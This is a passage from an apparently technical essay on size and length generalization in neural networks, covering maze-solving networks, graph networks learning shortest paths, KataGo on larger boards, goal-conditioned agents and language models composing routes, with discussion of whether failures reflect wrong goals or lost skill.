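The method works on a maze of any size if the maze has no loops. Each cell on the route always keeps a neighbour on each side, so it never becomes a dead end, and every side branch has a tip where filling can start. A loop has no tip, and each of its cells has two neighbours within the loop, so all of them stay white, even when the loop is attached to a side branch that the shortest path never enters.

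Dead-end filling and shortest path give the same answer on every loop-free maze, whatever its size, so making the maze larger without adding loops can't distinguish them the way adding shelves distinguished the warehouse robot's two policies. A perfect score at 99 by 99 rules out many poor rules, such as memorising layouts, but it is no evidence for one of these two over the other.

#### How closely the network matches the method

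Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with the recurrent network's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes. Any correct solver would match dead-end filling on loop-free mazes, so the better evidence that the network learned this method comes from mazes with loops, where both went wrong in the same way. The fixed-point network matched far less often, although its answers usually looked like dead-end filling with some stretches of white missing.

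*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* also gives some evidence about the steps in between. A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, retrained Bansal's network and plotted its output after each pass on a 33-by-33 maze. Negative marks spread back from the dead ends and stopped at each junction until only one branch was still undecided. The researcher suggests that training would find this method because the network had to give a workable answer after any number of passes, which favours a quick procedure, and dead ends all over the maze can fill at the same time. The evidence comes from one maze and one retrained network, but it agrees well with the larger comparison.

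When the start has several neighbours, the network behaves less like dead-end filling. Dead-end filling solves these mazes because it never fills the start, however many exits it has, but the network often failed on them. The FAR AI post suggests that the network marks the start as part of the route and spreads that mark outwards. This worked when the start had a single exit, which had to be on the route, but with three exits the mark could spread down the wrong ones. Knutson and colleagues note that the mistakes were often in the start cell or right next to it, which fits this explanation. However, other answers were missing large pieces of the route, and they found no clear pattern overall, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that the network approximates dead-end filling.

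#### When size would expose the rule

Larger mazes fail to expose dead-end filling only if they are as free of loops as the small ones, and a small calculation shows how fragile that condition is. A 9-by-9 maze has just 25 cells, in five rows of five, because the count of nine includes the positions of the walls between them. In a loop-free maze with *k* rows of *k* cells, there are (*k* − 1)² walls between neighbouring cells, and removing any one of them creates a loop. If each is missing with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

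$$P(\text{no loop}) = (1-p)^{(k-1)^2}.$$

Suppose one such wall in a thousand is missing. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 of these walls, so 1.6% of such mazes contain a loop, and dead-end filling would solve the rest correctly. A 99-by-99 maze has 2,401, so about 91% of such mazes contain at least one loop. A tester could easily dismiss the few failures in small mazes as noise, but the same rule would fail on about nine in ten large mazes. Larger mazes make a rare situation common, as longer episodes did in Monster Gridworld.

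### What training on loops repaired

The obvious remedy is to put loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9-by-9 mazes and varied the probability that each wall was missing from 0 to 99%. They used Bansal's recurrent design and, because they had trouble adapting Anil's code for training, a simpler fixed-point network of their own.

The recurrent network's accuracy over all the test mazes jumped when the probability rose from zero to 1%. By the formula above, a probability of 1% puts at least one loop in about 15% of the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues suspect that the network had switched to a different kind of method that can cope with loops.

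But they could not identify that method, and the networks that learned to handle loops lost some of their ability to solve larger mazes. The recurrent network trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. As the share of missing walls in training rose, the networks became less able to solve mazes bigger than those they had trained on, and their answers matched no single algorithm consistently. Training with loops seems to have replaced a rule that was wrong for mazes with loops but worked at larger sizes with one that was roughly right but worked poorly at larger sizes. Some of the decline may come from the test mazes, since at the same probability of a missing wall, a 29-by-29 maze has about twelve times as many loops as a 9-by-9 one.

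Network design also mattered. Knutson and colleagues' fixed-point network handled mazes with loops better than the other networks did, although its training mazes had none. In one maze it found a route that differed from the reference solution but was equally short, and in another it found a valid route of length 11 when the shortest was 8. Its training mazes favoured neither dead-end filling nor shortest path, so its inductive biases presumably explain why it learned something closer to the intended function than the recurrent network did.

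Etcheverry and colleagues show that a network can learn to compare routes when its training requires it. They trained a network on 30-by-30 mazes that often have several routes, with reference answers from A\*, another shortest-path algorithm. On new mazes of the same size, 86.6% of its answers matched the reference exactly, and it scored 94.7% on a measure based on breadth-first search, which also finds shortest paths. In one illustrated maze, the network first found a valid but long route, then improved it twice to reach the shortest. However, they trained and tested this network at only one size, and a different network solved the 201-by-201 mazes, so the results don't show whether one network can both compare routes and solve mazes larger than those it trained on.

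### Is a wrong rule a wrong goal?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures on loops. These failures resemble the one in CoinRun. The training mazes never had a loop, just as the coin never moved during CoinRun training, and both systems then behaved in an orderly and competent way that wasn't what their designers wanted.

Still, a maze solver is not an agent. It outputs a picture and takes no actions in the maze, and its output doesn't affect its next input. Langosco and colleagues' definition depends on whether the pursuit of some reward explains a system's behaviour better than an unoptimized rule does. "Fill every dead end" is such a rule, and it already predicts nearly all of the recurrent network's answers, so saying that the network *wants* to keep loops white would add nothing. The FAR AI post does count the network as technically a learned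 optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that its range of possible goals is too narrow to tell us much about more capable systems.

Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems that aren't agents, and whether this case fits it depends on whether a little tuning would repair the network. Knutson and colleagues' retraining did not test this, because their new networks started from random values. To test it, someone would have to train the original recurrent network briefly on mazes with loops and see whether it learned to find shortest paths much faster than a new network would. If it did, the case would fit the definition; otherwise, the failure would be one of capability, because the network would lack the skill.

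We can therefore learn little from the maze results about how often agents acquire wrong goals. But the results do show that success at larger sizes is weaker evidence that a system, including an agent, learned the intended goal than it looks. If the most urgent parcels in every warehouse happened to be on the nearest shelves, the robot that ignores the labels would deliver every parcel on time, whether there were ten shelves or ten thousand. We would discover that it doesn't read the deadlines only by testing it in a warehouse with a different arrangement.

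## Graph networks and board-game players on larger graphs and boards

The maze networks could process a picture of any size because they applied the same small block of layers at every position. Many networks that work on graphs or play board games share this design, so they can process a larger input by applying the same parameters more times. Whether they still give the right answer depends on the problem. Researchers have proved that suitably trained networks can still find the shortest routes through larger graphs. For board games, where the network has to estimate who is winning, the evidence comes from match results.

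### One step for graphs of any size

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads, and each edge may have a weight, such as the length of the road. The leading way to apply neural networks to graphs, according to Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, is message passing. Every node holds a short list of numbers. In each round it collects its neighbours' numbers, combines them, and updates its own. Write *h*ᵥ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the numbers at node *v* after *t* rounds, *N*(*v*) for its neighbours, and *w*ᵤᵥ for the weight of the edge between *u* and *v*. Then

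$$h_v^{(t)} = \text{update}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \text{combine}\big\{(h_u^{(t-1)}, w_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big).$$

The network learns the two functions during training and uses the same ones at every node. "Combine" might add up the neighbours' numbers, average them, or take the smallest. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so it applies to four nodes or four million. After *t* rounds, a node's numbers can reflect anything up to *t* edges away.

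The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest distances, has exactly this form. Each node stores the length of the best route found so far from a starting node. The start stores 0 and the others store a number larger than any possible route. In each round, every node looks at each neighbour's stored distance plus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the smallest result, or its own number if that is smaller still:

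$$x_v^{(t)} = \min\big\{x_v^{(t-1)},\ x_u^{(t-1)} + w_{uv} : u \in N(v)\big\}.$$

Suppose a graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, and S is the start. The edge S–A has length 1, S–B has length 4, A–B has length 2, and B–C has length 1. With 100 as the large number, the stored distances change as follows:

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
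| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first round, B's distance is 4, the length of the direct road. In the second, it drops to 1 + 2 = 3 because the route through A is shorter, but C's distance is still based on B's value from the first round, so it is 4 + 1 = 5. C's distance drops to 3 + 1 = 4 in the third round, and nothing changes after that.

Adding a thousand nodes to this graph would not change the step, but it might increase the number of rounds needed, because after *t* rounds a node stores only the best route with at most *t* edges. A network that has learned the step correctly can therefore handle a graph of any size, but it needs more rounds to find routes with more edges.

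### A guarantee that covers every size

A network could learn this step from a handful of tiny graphs, and a very small network shows why. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, analysed one with five adjustable numbers. Leaving aside the operations that turn negative values into zero, it computes

$$h_v = p \cdot \min_u\,(q\,x_u + r\,w_{uv} + s) + t.$$

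This equals the Bellman–Ford step whenever *pq* = 1, *pr* = 1 and *ps* + *t* = 0. Eight graphs of one or two edges each are enough to test those three conditions. A network that is nearly right on all eight must nearly meet the conditions, so it must also be nearly right on every other graph.

A realistic network has thousands of parameters, which give it many more ways to fit a few small graphs. To deal with this, Nerem and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for every nonzero parameter. They proved that no network can fit their training graphs with fewer nonzero parameters than Bellman–Ford needs, so the solution with the fewest is the right one. However, ordinary training can't directly minimize this count, because it works by following the slope of the loss and a count has no slope to follow.

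Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, replaced the count with a weighted sum of the parameters' sizes, which training can minimize. Let *X* be the set of training graphs, θ the network's parameters, and η the strength of the penalty. The regularized loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_X(\theta) = \text{average error on } X + \eta \times \text{penalty}(\theta).$$

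They proved that there is a set *X* of only *K* + 1 graphs, each a simple chain of nodes, with the following property. If a network with *K* rounds of message passing brings this loss within ε of its lowest possible value, with ε below ½, then for every node of every graph

$$\big|h_v - x_v^{(K)}\big| \le \varepsilon\,\big(x_v^{(K)} + 1\big).$$

If ε is 0.01, for example, the network's answer for a node at distance 4 is off by at most 0.05, no matter how many nodes the graph has.

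The guarantee covers graphs with many loops, even though the training chains have none. The dead-end-filling maze network also trained without loops, but it failed once they appeared. The graph networks do better because their designers built in a step that takes a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman–Ford does, and because the penalty discourages anything more complicated. The main weakness of the result as evidence about AI systems generally is that the designers had to know the right algorithm before they could build a network to fit it. Nobody has such an algorithm for running a company's inbox, and even language models trained on shortest-path problems don't have the minimum step built in.

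#### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee holds for graphs of any size, but it covers only the best route with at most *K* edges, where *K* is the number of rounds in the network. Running the trained network again on its own output can find longer routes, but any errors may build up.

Nerem and colleagues trained networks on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and tested them on graphs of 1,000 nodes. A network trained without a penalty had an average relative error of 1.8% after one run and 9.5% after three. With a penalty, the error was about 0.4% in both cases. A network that has learned almost the right step can therefore have a small error after one run and a much larger one after several.

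Other assumptions are more technical. Wittig and colleagues fix the number of message-passing layers at exactly *K* and let each node combine only a single number from its neighbours. The strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training chains both grow exponentially with *K*, which could make the method impractical when *K* is large. The theorem also assumes the low loss without proving that ordinary training will reach it, so someone still has to train the network and check.

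They also prove a more general theorem, which isn't specific to shortest paths. It applies if a finite set of examples can come within any chosen distance of every possible input, and if similar inputs have similar answers. The network must also be able to approximate the algorithm without its own output changing too sharply from one input to the next. Let *f* be the network, *f*\* the correct algorithm, *x* any input, and *xᵢ* the training example closest to it. Then

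$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|.$$

The first term is small because the penalty limits how sharply the network's output can change. The middle term is small if training succeeds, and the last is small because the algorithm itself gives similar answers to similar inputs.

A finite set of examples can come close to every one of infinitely many graphs, because a node in an enormous graph can have almost the same surroundings as a node in a small one, and an average or a minimum over neighbours needn't change much when there are more of them. The theorem covers PageRank, which scores web pages by their links. Stopping PageRank after *K* rounds leaves an error of at most ξᴷ, where ξ is the damping factor, which controls how much of a page's score comes from its neighbours. With ξ at 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a web of any size.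 In general, though, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable training set exists, and finding it may take a great deal of computation.

#### What message passing cannot learn

Ordinary message passing cannot solve some problems, however it is trained. Wittig and colleagues show that it cannot approximate shortest distances unless the input marks the starting node. Without the mark, nodes with identical surroundings always get identical numbers, even if one is next to the start and the other is far away. Marking one node isn't enough for finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. That problem needs a more powerful network design.

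A graph network can count a node's neighbours exactly with one round of addition, but the general theorem doesn't apply to this task. Each number of neighbours needs a different answer, and there is no largest number, so no finite set of examples comes close to covering every case. A network might still learn to count neighbours at every size, but this theorem can't guarantee it. The same problem arises whenever the most connected nodes gain neighbours as the graph grows.

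#### Tests on 64 and 1,024 nodes

Wittig and colleagues trained networks to run two or three rounds of Bellman–Ford and tested them on random graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes. On their most varied test set, the error score was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. Networks whose input didn't mark the starting node scored above 0.8 at both sizes, as expected from the impossibility result.

The kind of penalty also mattered. Penalizing a plain sum of the parameters' sizes gave errors somewhat under twice as large as penalizing the weighted sum. With a penalty on the squares of the parameters, the average error was about ten times as large, and at 1,024 nodes the standard deviation across the three training runs exceeded their average. None of these errors grew steadily with the size of the graph, so they came mainly from learning the step imperfectly.

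### Neighbourhoods that small graphs do not contain

A local rule has a good chance of staying correct when neighbourhoods in a large graph resemble those in a small one, but often they do not. For example, if every pair of nodes has a 10% chance of being joined, a node has about five neighbours in a 50-node graph and about a hundred in a 1,000-node graph. In many models of social networks, the best-connected node gains neighbours as the network grows, even if the average number of neighbours stays the same.

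*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of how graph networks can fail on larger graphs. A network can count a graph's edges correctly by counting each node's neighbours, adding up the counts and halving the total. Another network might count correctly for nodes with up to 20 neighbours but give wrong counts for the rest. If no node in the training graphs has more than 20 neighbours, the two networks earn the same score on every training graph. The warehouse robot's two policies likewise scored the same before anyone added shelves.

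They proved that a bad solution of this kind exists for any graph-level task that message passing can solve, provided that every large graph contains some neighbourhood missing from the small ones. The bad network may need up to three extra layers. This doesn't show that training will find the bad solution, but for edge counting they also showed that a one-layer network trained on graphs with too little variety will, with probability 1, reach a solution that fails on other sizes. The correct solution generally doesn't have the smallest parameters, so the usual penalties on parameter size would not lead to it. A penalty on complexity happened to favour the intended algorithm for shortest paths, but the edge-counting result shows that we can't rely on such a penalty for every task.

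Their experiments on artificial graphs agreed with this. Networks did worse on large graphs the more the neighbourhoods differed from those in the smaller training graphs. As a partial remedy, they also trained the networks to describe neighbourhoods in unlabelled large graphs. This raised accuracy on large real-world graphs by 4% on average, but it requires some of the large graphs in advance.

#### A local task and a global one

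Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, tested several network designs on two tasks. They trained the networks on artificial graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, then tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and of 550 to 700. The first task was to identify the community each node belonged to. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. The generator sets the average number of neighbours separately from the number of nodes, so nodes in the larger graphs had much the same surroundings as those in the training graphs, and the task depended on those surroundings.

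The other task was to count all the triangles in the graph, which are sets of three nodes joined to one another. Only three designs learned to do this well on graphs of the training size. One of them, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the values from neighbouring nodes, failed on the larger graphs. The other two, both of which have components beyond plain message passing, maintained their performance.

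Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that GIN had overfitted to the graph sizes it trained on. Yehudai and colleagues point out that message passing can't in general tell whether a node is part of a triangle, so the network may have estimated the count from a proxy that usually accompanied triangles in small graphs, such as the number of edges. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, this is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a network that can't detect triangles couldn't learn to count them with a little extra training.

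#### Highly connected nodes

The longest jump in size comes from Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*. They trained networks to predict how a quantity at each node changes over time, such as infection spreading between people or activity spreading between regions of the brain. The networks trained on graphs of 64 nodes and faced test graphs of up to 8,192. In the five systems they studied, the true rate of change at node *i* has the form

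$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f(x_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} g(x_i)\,h(x_j),$$

and the networks had the same form, with *f*, *g* and *h* left to learn. The same equation governs the system at every size, which made this a best case for transfer.

The error hardly rose with graph size in any of the five systems when nodes had similar numbers of neighbours, but it rose noticeably in most of them when a few hubs had far more neighbours than the rest. Because of the sum over neighbours, a node with more neighbours reaches larger values of *x* in the models of gene regulation, population change and brain activity. Larger graphs have bigger hubs, whose values go beyond the range in the training data, where the learned *f*, *g* and *h* are unreliable. In the infection model, a node's value does not keep growing with its connections, and the error stayed low even on graphs with large hubs.

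A minimum over neighbours is safer than a sum in this respect, because adding neighbours can't increase it. In Bellman–Ford, a hub with a thousand neighbours still stores only one distance. The networks Laber and colleagues tested had learned a formula that was accurate over the range of values in small graphs, but the larger graphs contained values outside that range. Nothing in the results suggests that the networks had learned to predict something other than the intended quantity.

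### Training on small boards and playing on large ones

A board game adds an opponent and a goal. The standard method for learning to play one comes from AlphaZero, a program that trains by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses both to look ahead before choosing a move. Such networks are usually built for one board size, as *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) notes, so a developer can't train a network on a smaller version of the game and then use it on the full-size board.

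In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) replaced AlphaZero's network with a graph network. Each square is a node joined to the squares beside, above and below it, and one extra node connects to every square so that information can cross the board quickly. They also had the network evaluate random parts of the board and combined the results with its evaluation of the whole board.

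One player trained for three days on Othello boards from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and another trained for two and a half days on Gomoku boards from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. The player with more pieces at the end wins Othello, and the first to get five in a row wins Gomoku. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as ½, the trained players averaged 0.85 on 16-by-16 Othello and 0.80 on 17-by-17 Gomoku against a simple opponent that followed a hand-written scoring rule.

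A harder test was against AlphaZero players that had trained on the large boards themselves, for about ten times as long:

| Game | Largest training board | Test board | Average score against AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 0.54 |
| Othello | 8 × 8 | 20 × 20 | 0.84 |
| Gomoku | 9 × 9 | 17 × 17 | 1.00 |
| Gomoku | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 1.00 |

A third player trained on Go boards up to 9 by 9 and won about 77.5% of its games on 15 by 15. The higher scores on larger boards may mostly reflect weaker opponents rather than better play, because a large board takes longer to learn. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv had limited computing power, so their AlphaZero players used a smaller network than the original, and they say the 19-by-19 Gomoku opponent played poorly. The results against the simple scoring rule, which works the same way on every board, are better evidence that skill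 carried over.

Gomoku also depends more on local patterns than Othello does. When Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv let a player see only portions of the board, it scored 0.05 against AlphaZero on 16-by-16 Othello but 0.55 on 17-by-17 Gomoku. Five in a row is the same small pattern on any board, while an Othello majority depends on every square, so a local rule is closer to the actual aim of Gomoku. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, a network made only of parts that don't depend on board size can also train on one size and play on larger or smaller boards without further training.

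#### KataGo beyond 19 by 19

The most widely used example is KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how a single network learned to play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. Most of its layers apply the same local transformation at every point. Other layers average over the whole board and multiply some of these averages by a number that depends on the board's width, because quantities such as the final score grow with the board's area.

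Later versions of KataGo trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and the developer released code that let them play on boards up to 29 by 29. In *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, a discussion on a Go forum, the developer reports that they seemed to play fairly well on the larger boards without any training on them. According to the release notes, KataGo's evaluations of a position may be more biased or noisier on larger boards, especially its estimates of the exact score. The network may also fail to determine whether an extremely large group of stones will live or die.

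A later project makes it possible to estimate how much strength was missing. A volunteer known as Friday9i spent months training an official KataGo network further on large boards, and the resulting network is available on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, a thread on another Go forum, gives results of matches against an official network in which both sides examined the same number of positions per move. The specially trained network was stronger by about 25 Elo rating points on 19 by 19 (equivalent to winning roughly 54% of games), 200 on 25 by 25 (76%), and 600 on 29 by 29 (97%). On 29 by 29 it won 395 of 405 games and lost 9.

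These are informal results from an enthusiast, but the gap is too large to be luck, and it grows with board size. The small difference on 19 by 19 makes it unlikely that the new network was just better at Go overall. The official network still played recognisable Go at 29 by 29. It made frequent errors on boards from 30 by 30 to 40 by 40, and on larger ones it needed almost constant supervision to keep it from making major mistakes or passing while there were still moves worth making. Friday9i reported in the same thread that KataGo still made occasional scoring errors after training on large boards, particularly above 40 by 40.

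### Where a game player's goal sits

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a program such as KataGo still has the rules of its game after training. If its search reaches the end of a game, the rules correctly determine the winner on a board of any size. The intended goal is therefore written into the program by hand and stays the same as the board grows.

The search seldom gets that far. In the version that Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv describe, each round of search follows promising moves down to a position it hasn't examined yet, and assigns that position a value:

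$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the actual result} & \text{if the game is over at } s, \\ \text{the network's estimate} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search then passes this value back up the line of moves that led there. Each move's value is the average of all the values found after it, and the program tends to play the move the search has explored most.

Their player ran 100 rounds of search per move. Each round examines one new position, so a fresh search can reach at most 100 moves ahead, even if every round extends the same line. A full game of 16-by-16 Othello takes 252 moves, one for each square that starts empty. The search therefore can't reach a full board during roughly the first 150 moves, and in practice it stops well short of 100 moves ahead because it spreads over many lines. On a 6-by-6 board, only 32 squares start empty, so the search reaches finished games, where the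 rules determine the winner, far sooner. As the board grows, more of the game depends on the learned estimate and less on the hand-written definition of winning.

Over most of a large-board game, the program's moves are best explained by the objective of reaching positions that the network rates highly. This matches winning as long as the ratings are right. But if the network overrates, for example, positions where the program holds a huge group of stones that the opponent can capture, the search will skilfully steer towards them. Searching a few moves further ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture. The CoinRun critic similarly overrated the end of the level, although that agent had no search and no copy of the rules to correct it.

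Part of the reason estimates fail with size may lie in how the network combines local results. In the design that Wu published, one of the averages that feed into KataGo's estimate of the winner is multiplied by

$$\frac{(b-14)^2 - 10}{100},$$

where *b* is the width of the board. On boards from 9 to 19 wide, this number lies between −0.10 and 0.15. On a board 29 wide it is 2.15, about fourteen times the largest value that the network met in training. The formula is sensible, since the score should grow with the area of the board, but the network has had no chance to learn what to do with such a large number. Laber and colleagues' hubs caused trouble in the same way.

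Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv's network has the opposite problem. It estimates the winner by averaging over all squares, so a threat that affects the same few squares moves the average less than a third as much on a 17-by-17 board as on a 9-by-9 one. The extra node that connects to every square may partly offset this.

A network can also learn to predict the parts that the rules add up to get a score. KataGo predicts which player will own each point at the end of a Go game, and the score is essentially the number of points each side owns, adjusted by a bonus for the second player. Adding up correct predictions for single points would therefore give the correct score on any board. Wu used these predictions mainly to speed up training, because their errors identify which part of the board the network misjudged. The network still estimates the winner separately. The predictions also would not remove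 the difficulty with very large groups, since misjudging one group assigns all of its points to the wrong player.

KataGo's errors on huge boards look more like a loss of skill than the pursuit of a different goal. It misjudges the score, passes too early and misreads large groups, and no single alternative aim explains all three. Shah and colleagues' test is whether a little tuning would restore the intended behaviour. The answer is unclear here, because Friday9i's training took months but started from a network that already played well. To establish a different goal, someone would have to show that the errors consistently lean one way, for example that the official network keeps building large groups on 29-by-29 boards and keeps losing them. The rules of the game make this easy to check, since the program could play each such position to the end and compare the result with its estimate.

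## Agents trained on short routes and given long ones

KataGo's program contains the rules of Go, so its definition of winning stays correct on a board of any size. An agent that receives its goal as an input similarly doesn't have to infer it from past rewards, and on a longer route it only has to act on the same goal for more steps. In most experiments with longer routes, agents become less skilled as the route grows. A few results suggest that the stated goal can also have less influence on what they do.

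### Reaching distant goals by way of near ones

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal, and returns an action. In a maze, for example, a single policy could go to any cell chosen as the goal. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones.

Let *d*(*s*, *g*) be the smallest number of steps from *s* to *g*. The return trip may take a different number, for example if there is a one-way door. Going through a waypoint *w* can never shorten the best route, so

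$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g),$$

and the two sides are equal when *w* lies on a shortest route. A policy is optimal for a start and a goal if it takes a shortest route between them. Horizon generalization means that if the policy is optimal for every pair up to some distance *c* apart, it is optimal for every pair at any distance.

The second definition concerns waypoints. Suppose a planner chooses a waypoint *w* on the way from *s* to *g*. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action for either destination:

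$$\pi(s, g) = \pi(s, w).$$

A driver going from London to Edinburgh via York should make the same first turn whether she enters Edinburgh or York into her satnav.

Planning invariance lets a policy that is optimal over short distances remain optimal over long ones. Suppose a policy is optimal for goals up to 10 steps away and is given a goal 16 steps away. A planner can pick a waypoint 8 steps along a shortest route. The policy is optimal for that waypoint, so its first step towards the waypoint is also a first step on a shortest route to the goal. Planning invariance guarantees that the policy takes the same step when given the goal itself. The goal is now 15 steps away, and the same argument, with a new halfway waypoint each time, applies to every later step until the policy reaches the goal.

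The argument works for any goal up to 20 steps away, since the halfway point is then at most 10 steps away. The policy is therefore optimal up to 20 steps, and repeating the argument from there extends this to 40, then 80:

$$\text{optimal up to } c \ \Rightarrow\ \text{optimal up to } 2c \ \Rightarrow\ \text{optimal up to } 4c \ \Rightarrow\ \dots$$

Myers and colleagues proved that such policies exist. One way to get them is to learn a distance that obeys the inequality above and always choose the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. They also constructed policies without planning invariance that are optimal at one distance but fail one step beyond it.

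#### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies only if the policy has mastered every short trip from every starting point and the long trips pass only through states that the short trips included. It therefore covers longer routes through a familiar environment, but not a larger environment. It would apply to a warehouse robot that had practised short trips between all hundred shelves, but not to one that had seen only ten of them.

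Planning invariance alone doesn't ensure that a policy trained on short routes will succeed on long ones. A policy that moves at random acts the same whatever its goal, so it is perfectly planning invariant, but it can't reliably reach even nearby goals. The planner's waypoints also have to lie on short routes, since a policy could be invariant to a bad planner and follow it the wrong way.

Real policies fall short of optimal, so each doubling of the distance loses some success. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of success that survives a doubling. If the policy always succeeds within some starting distance, they measure its total reach, in multiples of that distance, as

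$$\text{reach} = 1 + \eta(2-1) + \eta^2(4-2) + \eta^3(8-4) + \dots$$

This sum is 1.125 when η is 0.1, so the policy gains little beyond its starting distance. When η is at least ½, the sum is infinite, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the previous one and success falls by no more than half.

Assuming that each doubling of distance multiplies the success rate by a constant η is more optimistic than assuming a constant chance of error per step. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 10 metres, an η of 0.8 gives success rates of 64% at 20 metres, 51% at 40 and 41% at 80. If every metre carries the same risk instead, each doubling squares the success rate, giving 64%, 41% and 17%.

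#### Simulated robots on longer trips

Myers and colleagues started with a simple navigation task in which a table could store the distance between every pair of states. They estimated the distances from short trips, then corrected them repeatedly. Whenever a route through a waypoint was shorter than the estimate, they replaced the estimate with that route's length. This is much the same as a Bellman–Ford step. A policy based on the corrected distances did almost as well on distant goals as on near ones.

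With neural networks, the results depended on the design. CMD-1, a method whose network is built so that its distances obey the inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5. Across the methods, policies that gained less from waypoints tended to keep more of their success at longer distances. The random policy was the exception, as expected.

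In a harder task, the experimenters trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away, and no method generalized perfectly to longer trips. They also tested goals up to 50 metres away in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, and CMD-1 retained more of its success than a standard method did. The robots kept receiving the correct goal in all these tasks, and nothing in the results suggests that they headed for a different one.

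### Language models that solve both halves of a route

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that language models often can't divide a long route into short ones. They trained small models from scratch, first on random walks, which taught the models which places are next to each other, and then on shortest routes through one map with 2,000 places. Each prompt named a start and a destination, and the model had to answer with a string of compass directions, without reasoning first.

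On completely separate maps, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time if it was no longer than the routes in training. They did much worse on longer routes, even on the training map.

A longer route contains more places to go wrong, so Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, each short enough to fall within the training range. They then asked the model for the two parts separately and for the whole route:

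| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct when both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Among the longest routes, the models failed on about two in five of those whose two parts they could solve separately. They would have solved nearly all of these if they failed only because long routes contain more difficult stretches. Giving the models a waypoint helps a great deal, so they lack what Myers and colleagues call planning invariance.

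Adding a few routes slightly longer than the tested length to the training data fixed most of the failures at that length. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12%, and routes of 80 steps made performance worse.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct shortest route, made long training more stable but did not remove the limit. Its results never exceeded the best the model had achieved by imitating correct answers. Generating ten answers and choosing the shortest raised success at every length, but success still fell as routes grew longer. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a current model could get. The comparison between whole routes and their parts is more useful because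 it rules out accumulating errors as the main explanation for the decline.

### The same kind of step, more times

A model that reasons step by step may still fail to combine steps it can do separately. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number in the next problem. An open model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%.

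They explain the gap with a second factor. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem on its own and σⱼ is the chance of correctly carrying the earlier results into step *j*, the chance *s*ⱼ of still being right after that step is

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1.$$

If every σⱼ is 1, this reduces to the constant-rate formula. Part of the gap may come from the links between problems, which add small conversions such as multiplying the last answer by ten. But more training on single problems raised the score on two-problem chains only to 39.4%, while training on single problems and then on pairs raised it to 56.2%. This suggests the model needed practice at carrying results forward.

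Training only on chains of five problems brought no improvement on long chains. The model initially solved only 3.6% of them and was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so it had very few successes to learn from. Training on chains that grew from one problem to five raised the share solved to 9.8%.

#### When length alone makes training collapse

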